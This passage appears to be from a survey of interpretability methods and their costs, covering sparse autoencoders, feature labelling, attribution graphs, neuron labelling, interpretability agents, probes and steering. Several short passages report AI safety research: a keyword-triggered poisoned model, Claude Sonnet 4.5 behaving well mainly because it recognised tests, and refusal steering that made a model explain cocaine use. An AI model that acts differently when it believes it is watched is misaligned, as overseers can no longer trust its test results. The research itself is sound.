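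*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes networks that span several layers, for tracing circuits. Google DeepMind (2025) says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first version, and trained networks with more than a trillion parameters in total. This work has to be repeated for each generation of models, and Neuronpedia already lists a separate set of SAEs for Gemma 4.

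### Writing and scoring the labels

An SAE produces numbered features without labels. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled feature 585 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations".

Automatic labelling usually has three steps. A program runs the model on a large body of text and records where each feature is active. A language model then reads some of the passages where a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature. Finally, a language model given only this description predicts where the feature will be active in other passages, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

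In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each label, GPT-4 used it to guess the neuron's activation on every token, and the guesses were compared with the real activations. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly.

A year later EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving came from scoring labels with a test called detection, in which a language model reads a few passages and picks those in which the feature should be active, instead of simulating every token. The prices below are for a million features in July 2024.

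| Step | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written per feature | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a label | 963 | 30 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Scoring by detection | 778 | 12 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Scoring by simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Labelling 34 million features at EleutherAI's overall rates would cost about $29,000 to $193,000. Labelling is a small part of F compared with training the SAEs.

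The more serious problem is that many labels are wrong in ways the scores don't show. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, while "stop after don't" is too narrow. Detection identifies the narrow label as wrong, because the feature is active in passages that the label excludes. It is much worse at identifying the broad one, because it contrasts active passages with random ones, and few random passages contain "stop" at all. When EleutherAI had a language model use each label to write sentences that should activate the feature, a significant fraction of the labels produced sentences that did not.

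Better evidence can improve labels. Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations turned out too narrow, and examples from the whole range of strengths worked better. EleutherAI also began testing labels against passages that activate similar features, which is a harder test than random text. Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One feature in a small model called Pythia was active on an apparently random mix of function words and punctuation. The labelling model could make sense of it only with the added information that the feature raised the probability of "her", "she" and "herself".

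High average scores can also mislead because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well as SAEs trained on real models. Some of what these scores measure must therefore come from patterns in the text.

Even accurate labels take time to read. An SAE gives a separate set of active features for every token, so a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. To reduce this reading, Anthropic tested a turn-averaged SAE, which averages the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before extracting features. If 50 features are active per token, a 200-token turn gives 10,000 activations to read with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged one.

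In one test, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features from the ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging loses specific words, so it suits questions about a model's general behaviour better than questions about a particular phrase.

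### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, show how a model's active features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. A list of active features leaves out these connections. The graphs rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features.

Transcoders make influence easy to calculate. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one as

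contribution = a · (d · e)

where a is the strength of the earlier feature on this prompt, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and e is the direction that the later feature reads. The product d · e depends only on weights, so a program can calculate it once for the whole model. If d · e is 0.5 and the earlier feature has strength 3, it contributes 1.5. A more accurate version also follows the signal through the layers in between, while holding attention and rescaling fixed at their values for the prompt.

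The program then removes weak connections and draws the rest as a graph from the input words to the answer. A person reads the labels and merges related features into groups. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

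Such results still take a lot of labour, because a short prompt requires a few hours of work and the graph may explain nothing. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so if every graph takes three hours to read, each prompt explained takes about 12 hours. The transcoders and labels are reusable, but c remains high because a person has to interpret each new graph.

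Golimblevskaia and colleagues automate part of this work with two methods. One of them, WeightLens, labels a feature from the model's weights, without example texts or a language model to write descriptions. It compares the direction the feature reads with the model's internal representation of every token and keeps the tokens that match unusually well. It adds candidates from strongly connected features in earlier layers, then runs the model to check that each token activates the feature. For features that depend on single words, its labels matched or beat those of existing methods. It cannot label features that depend on context, because no fixed set of tokens activates them.

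CircuitLens handles features that depend on context. It takes 100 passages that activate a feature, across the range of strengths, and traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention. It hides the other tokens, so the language model writing the label is given only the relevant words. It also groups passages by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. Two passages that share three of their six combined contributors, for example, have a similarity of 0.5. The language model describes each group separately, then combines the descriptions into one label. This helps when a feature has several unrelated triggers, which a single description of all the passages would not separate clearly. But both methods only label individual features, and someone still has to work out how the features in a graph together produced an answer.

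### What the lists leave out

No list of a model's features is complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their list of 34 million features covered only about 60% of the boroughs. Larger lists include rarer concepts but cost more to produce. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, who has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

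Adding features may not help if the model doesn't represent a concept as a direction. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that had learned to represent a car's position on a hill along a curve. When researchers moved the network's activation in a straight line between two positions, the output became garbled on the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. An SAE can cover a curve with many short straight pieces, but its feature list will then have dozens of narrow entries and none for "position".

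These gaps mean that a researcher auditing a model can't rule out deception when no feature for it is active, because the concept may be missing from the list. An active deception feature is still worth investigating.

SAEs have also lost to simpler methods on practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, simple baselines beat SAEs both at detecting concepts in a model and at steering its output towards them. A later paper argued that SAEs can outperform these baselines.

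The best defence of SAEs is that they are mainly useful when nobody yet knows which concept matters, and these comparisons don't test that. Someone who already has the labelled examples for a probe has little reason to search a list of millions of features. DeepMind's team apparently still saw a use for SAEs, since it released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results. SAEs also have some practical use. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists a project with the Japanese firm Rakuten that uses probes on SAE features to detect personal data. Still, anyone who needs a detector for one known concept would do better to try a simple probe first.

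### Reading neurons directly

Labelling the model's own neurons would avoid the need to train an SAE. Most researchers had given up on this because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. But Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. They used gradients to trace circuits made of neurons, much as attribution patching does for larger components.

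In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He also describes neurons that branch out during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

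The essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (each the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have just one main meaning. The 2023 project on the same model had interpreted only 1.7%.

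Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,200 neurons. That is 1.7%, so it is probably the source of the earlier figure. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, because its weaker activations may follow no pattern that a short label can describe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata says the share depends on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as "one thing".

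Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has this as his main complaint about the estimates. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the definition of a single meaning too loose and the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His deeper objection is that a harmful plan could depend on an odd combination of neurons, such as one for pointed objects firing together with one for socks, even if each neuron has a sensible label. Labels for single neurons therefore cannot guarantee a complete picture. In *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that current understanding covers less than 0.01% of leading models' workings.

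Cammarata's answer to the problem of combinations is to label everything. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata argues that each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding just the parts that matter most. If so, each new label would take less work as the list grew, which would greatly strengthen the case for a large one-time labelling effort. He says it is highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

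In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published better measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only that description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted simulated activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

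These results are much stronger than a judgement that a neuron "means one thing". But the 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, and a label that is too broad can easily pass that test, as it can EleutherAI's. The simulation covers only strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that labelling a neuron in a single pass often misses some of its meanings, and they also use several AI agents to find them.

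Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that this result came from one model and left out a block that processes every token. With that block included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to keep the rise in error within the same limit.

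inneratom-ai then applied the limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same rise appeared in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though in one it was only 1.4-fold. Larger models may have clearer neurons, as Cammarata argues, but anyone trying to account for a whole prediction has far more of them to read.

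Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it look unrelated, and its automatic label, which is based on those inputs, does not mention John.

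*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether such neurons are useful. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons to detect harmful text, without using any training examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled text. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

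## Having AI agents carry out the investigation

Even with circuit searches and feature labels, a person still has to decide what to test and work out what the results mean. An AI agent could do both, using the existing methods unchanged.

Agents can use patching and other interventions, so their conclusions can rest on the same causal evidence as a researcher's. They don't require training a new network for each model under study, so F, the fixed cost, stays close to zero. Agents can also do work that circuit searches don't do, such as writing contrasting prompts and describing what each component does. Much of the work is repetitive, so an agent can be useful without being better than an expert. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, note that interpretability tools now produce far more than anyone can read. One of Anthropic's tools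 produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes.

### The agent loop

Researchers at MIT developed the basic method in 2023 and 2024. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested it on more than 2,000 small functions that resemble parts of neural networks. The agent couldn't see inside a function, so it chose an input, ran the function, and used the output to test and revise its hypothesis. It repeated this until it could describe the function in words or code.

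One of these functions returned a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returned "undefined". An agent that tries only Japan and Mexico may conclude that the function returns the capital of every country. It has to try a country like Peru to discover the exception. Earlier automatic methods wrote descriptions from a fixed set of examples, so they could find the exception only if the set happened to include a South American country.

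To score descriptions of functions on numbers, the researchers ran the agent's code on inputs from −128 to 128 and compared the results with the real function's. For functions on words, they gave the description to another language model, which had to pick the matching input-output pair from three. The agents did better than methods that used fixed examples, but the best one still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents tended to find the general rule but miss local exceptions.

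In 2024, MIT researchers applied the same loop to real vision models with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. It had tools for finding images that strongly activate a neuron and for generating or editing images to test a hypothesis. For example, if a neuron responded to photographs of dogs on grass, MAIA could remove the grass to see whether the dog or the grass mattered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that in most earlier systems, people chose the experiments and the language model only interpreted the results.

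Language models have improved greatly since then, so the success rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current agents.

### Agents that explain circuits

*Pitfalls* built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained, including the one for indirect object identification. For each circuit, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of the components, and it investigated each component separately. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments, which could include patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

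The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But the same model did about as well in a much simpler system, where it received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one step, so choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage. The agent may not always have needed the experiments, since Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues.

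The published explanations were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 other passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published explanations can therefore lose marks for giving a more accurate one.

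*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reduces both problems by using 84 tiny transformers, each of which implements a known program for a task such as counting or sorting. The researchers know what all 163 components do, and the agent is unlikely to have read about them. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to a limit of three. The researchers ran it with four language models:

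| Language model | Component's role correct | Whole task correct | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because there were only five roles to choose from and always giving the most common one would have scored 44%. Most failures came at the testing stage. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

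The researchers then tried a real model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying whole tasks in the tiny models, explained one correctly and got seven wrong. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activations were correlated with the answer. Success on artificial circuits may therefore not carry over to real ones. HyVE was also given every circuit, so these results don't cover the work of finding one.

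An agent can also reach the right answer without doing the experiment. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Someone who read only the final explanations could not tell which ones were based on causal evidence. They could find out by reading the agent's log, but that takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

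### Repairing a model by editing its weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an agent to find and repair a fault in a language model. Weight-space programming means having a general-purpose language model read or change another network's weights directly, without the gradient descent used in ordinary training.

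The faulty model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. On maths problems it often repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 32,768-token limit. This happened in 85 of its first 96 test answers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The researchers gave Astra practice problems, a Python environment for reading and editing Qwen's weights, and up to 50 rounds of running the model.

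Astra traced the loops to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 wrote. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 of Qwen's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a maths benchmark | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
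| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of the improvement came from Qwen finishing its answers; the edit did not teach the model any maths. When the researchers tried the same approach on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. According to the Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that a small edit could fix. Many questions about larger models may have no compact answer either.

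The size of the gain also depends on Qwen's sampling settings. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrank sharply under different settings.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a helpful edit by search. Astra could have done this, because it could run Qwen and see what happened. But according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, the MIT team published its logs, including the instructions, Astra's replies, the code it ran, the test results and the edited networks. Other researchers can therefore check whether Astra had a correct explanation before it made the edit.

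In other experiments, Astra read the weights of small networks as plain lists of numbers, without tools. It identified which networks played Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway, and it also wrote game-playing networks from scratch. It could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with or flatter its users), but it succeeded when it could also inspect the models' attention patterns. This suggests that reading weights does not replace running the model.

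### What a replication found

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. They confirmed the main results on small networks but did not rerun the Qwen edit. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the four games correctly in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the original answers must have depended on how the weights were arranged.

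Much of the information was in the first layer. Each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one square of a ten-by-ten board. If an object never appears in a square during training, the weights from that input stay small, so a simple heatmap of the weights shows a person where the objects appeared, such as the bottom row for Breakout's paddle or the corridors of Pac-Man's maze.

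The team trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could work out more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly reported that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the moving hazards but never identified the ship as their source.

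Astra did better in one of its three runs on the third game, in which the player stays on one row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In that run, it reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, and correctly suggested shooting. It missed this in the other two runs. Astra could thus reliably work out where things were, but usually not what the actions did. This would limit its use in an audit, which would need to establish how a model behaves.

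The researchers also gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned so that a keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra could read the files but could not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers added the poison after training, Astra was right in seven runs out of ten, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did.

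Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were much more successful at translating a network into a program. Each turned the Breakout network that Astra had written into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the team tested. This took Astra about four minutes and Opus about six. But Astra had built the network from simple rules, using only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Ordinary training uses nearly all of them, so a trained network would be much harder to translate.

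*WeightBench* (2026), another benchmark, found that language models can write working control networks from scratch but struggle to fix or compress existing models without damaging other abilities.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments by people. In an example from the MIT post that fits this view, Astra used a published method that the researchers had never mentioned to it, multiplying weight matrices to find heads that copy earlier text. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also saw the work as familiar, writing that "Astra is surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research".

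If Barez is right, an agent may do well on mechanisms like those in published papers and badly on unfamiliar ones. The models that Astra examined were also thousands of times smaller than Astra. The agent is still just as useful for routine work, because it saves time for researchers applying known methods to a new model. But success on small models with familiar faults is weak evidence that agents could explain a frontier model.

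### Compute in place of researcher time

In the cost formula, using an agent changes c, the cost of each query, from researcher hours to computing time, but the agent still has to start a new search for each question. If 1,000 questions each needed a session as long as the Qwen repair, they would take 20,300 hours of agent time. Running 100 sessions at once would reduce the wait to about eight and a half days, while one person explaining a circuit every working day would need about four years to explain 1,000 circuits.

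Having AI agents carry out the investigation saves a lot of time, but the work isn't amortised, because answering the thousandth question takes about as much computing as answering the first. An agent could store circuits or labels for later sessions, but some of the saving would then come from reusing earlier results, as with a feature list.

The number of tokens an agent uses per question also varies widely. Astra needed about 9,000 output tokens to translate the Breakout network into code. On the poisoned models, a much smaller agent, Qwen3.8-27B, sometimes reached its limit of 300 turns without an answer, after reading about 10 million tokens and writing 150,000. A smaller agent can also be less reliable. Willison (2026) got the same Qwen model to interpret one of the game networks on a laptop, but it named the right game in only 38% of the 132 attempts run by Goworek and colleagues.

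### Whether agents can keep improving

People design most of an agent pipeline by hand, and for HyVE this included writing the prompts, supplying the tools, fixing the order of the steps and setting the limit of three hypotheses. Collecting more activations from the model under study does not improve any of these choices. If the agent keeps choosing weak tests, someone has to notice and change the design. A network trained to answer questions about activations can instead learn from more data without a new design. This is a serious argument against relying on agents in the long run.

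However, the language model inside the pipeline carries out most of the investigation, and AI companies are already spending heavily to improve it. Anyone using an agent can swap in a newer model and keep the same tools. Goworek and colleagues gave successive models the same weight-reading tests and found a large improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. The researchers suspect that the ability was a side effect of other training, perhaps on long coding tasks.

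Careful design still matters, even as general models improve. Removing either HyVE's observation stage or its testing stage lowered the share of tasks that the agent identified correctly by 1 to 18 percentage points, depending on the language model and the stage. HyVE's fixed steps also produced better explanations of individual components than Claude Code did with the same underlying model, on the tasks that the researchers gave to both.

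Developers could also train agents to do interpretability, using networks with known mechanisms so that a program can score the answers. Goworek and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that AI companies already train frontier models on similar tasks. Such training would weaken the objection that agents cannot learn from more data. A trained agent might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to run new ones for each question.

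## Learning each new concept from labelled examples

An AI agent has to run new experiments for every question, even one as narrow as whether a model has recognised a prompt as a test. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, a simpler method is to collect texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, record the model's activations on both, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.

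The argument for this approach is that a few hundred examples per question is a manageable amount of work. Language models can write the examples, and training takes a minute or less. Researchers can also measure the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, without having to interpret a graph or read an agent's log. In the cost formula, F is close to zero, c is moderate and r is tiny.

### Linear probes

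The usual classifier is a linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for activations with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The weights w then form a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

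An even simpler method needs no training. It subtracts one average from another:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the averages are (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 2) without it, so their difference v is (3, −1). A new activation of (4, 2) scores 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10, and another of (1, 1) scores 2. The midpoint of the two averages scores 6, so only the first activation counts as having the concept.

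An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so applying a probe to it takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations. Running the model takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, about two million times as many, so probes are attractive for monitoring live traffic.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) identifies two choices that researchers still have to make: how to turn labelled activations into a direction, and how to reduce the many activations in a sentence to the single one that a probe needs. Whatever they choose, a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

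A language model can write the examples, which saves a person's time. *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs, uses a language model to write training and test texts from descriptions of concepts.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

The best evidence that a small set of examples is enough for many different concepts comes from a study published in *Science* in February 2026. A team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan looked for 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding each concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single A100 graphics card. At that rate, all 512 would take under nine hours.

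The team tested its directions by steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations while the model runs. A positive multiple pushes the output towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. Unlike reading activations with a probe, steering tests whether a direction has a causal effect on the output. When the team weakened the concept of refusal, for example, a model explained how to use cocaine.

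The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) build the examples from 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with a prefix, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Each prompt is labelled by whether it has the prefix, so a new concept requires only a new prefix.

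This works well for concepts that a prompt can reliably bring about. It is less convincing for something like deception, because a model told to play a liar may not have the same activations as one that is actually deceiving its user.

To find a direction, the team used an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the study, apply it separately at each layer:

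1. The algorithm fits a function f that predicts a label by comparing a new activation with the training examples. Nearby examples count for more. The closeness of two activations x and z is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L), where L is a constant. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at first all directions count equally.
2. It calculates the gradient of f at each training activation, which shows the directions in which a small change would most alter the prediction. It then replaces M with the average of ∇f·∇fᵀ over all the examples, which gives those directions more weight.
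3. It repeats both steps several times with the updated M.
4. It takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction with the most influence on the predictions, as the direction for the concept.

The researchers then combine the readings from every layer in a final classifier to detect a concept. They report that as few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

The table compares RFM with logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, at detecting hallucinations from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In the transfer test, the researchers learned directions from answers to questions, then used them to detect hallucinations more generally. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is low if a detector misses many real cases or raises many false alarms.

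| Detector | Accuracy, same task | Accuracy, transfer | F1, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 0.720 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 0.638 |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 0.244 |

On the original task, an ordinary probe at one layer did almost as well as the most elaborate detector, and far better than GPT-4o, which scored 65.2% when asked to judge the answers. The elaborate detector's extra components mattered when the kind of hallucination changed. These detectors were trained on more than 10,000 labelled examples, so a few hundred may not be enough for every concept.

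Accuracy also varies between concepts. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), RFM probes recognised school maths problems with at least 99.8% accuracy in four models. On JailbreakBench, a test about getting round a model's safeguards, their accuracy ranged from 78.5% to 91.8%.

### Starting with the simplest method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries such methods first as a general policy. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains the policy with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, but only because it was so good at recognising them. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about a conversation with a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations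 as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. Nanda points out that years of work towards a near-complete understanding of models had contributed nothing to this result.

In what Nanda calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, such as making future models believe that they are not being tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They can still explore without a fixed task, but after about two weeks they should look for one that could show whether they have found anything true and useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by the team, recommends "method minimalism", in which researchers first try prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complex only when these fail.

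Nanda still sees a use for SAEs when nobody yet knows which concept matters. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. This uncertainty is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on ambitious methods, but it doesn't make a complex method a better choice for a question that a probe can answer.

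In practice, it is also hard to tell when a simple method has failed, because a probe that doesn't detect a concept may have been applied to the wrong part of the model.

### The search for the right place

Davarmanesh and colleagues show how much the choice of token matters. They kept the model, examples and algorithm the same, and changed only which token's activations they used. They chose from the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply. Using the marker that opens the reply's header, they could steer Llama 3.1 8B towards about 75% of the fears, compared with only about 10% using the marker that closes it. For moods, the closing marker worked better, with 99% compared with 73% for the opening one.

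The *Science* study had used the closing marker throughout. On this model, that token works for 49.3% of the 512 concepts, so someone who tried only that token could wrongly conclude that the model has no usable direction for the rest. But four candidate tokens at each of 32 layers give 4³² combinations, about 18 billion billion, which is far too many to try.

Davarmanesh and colleagues avoided this search by choosing, at each layer, the token that pays the most attention to the prefix. This raised the success rate to 78.2%. They reached about 95% by also using attention to set graded labels and to choose which layers to steer. The shortcut needs a prefix, so it would not help with ordinary transcripts where nobody knows where the concept comes from.

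Some researchers train a probe on the output of every attention head, which means 32 × 32 = 1,024 probes for Llama 2 7B (*Activations as Features*, 2025). This still takes little compute because each probe is small. But some of the probes will do well by luck, so the researchers need to check the best one on a fresh set of examples.

The search takes much more computing when the question is where a model stores a concept that it actually uses. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, answers this by learning a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, and swapping its contents between two runs. Suppose the concept is a person's birth year. The base prompt is "Albert Einstein was born in" and the second prompt, called the counterfactual, is "Marie Curie was a chemist". DAS replaces part of an activation from the first run with the matching part from the second:

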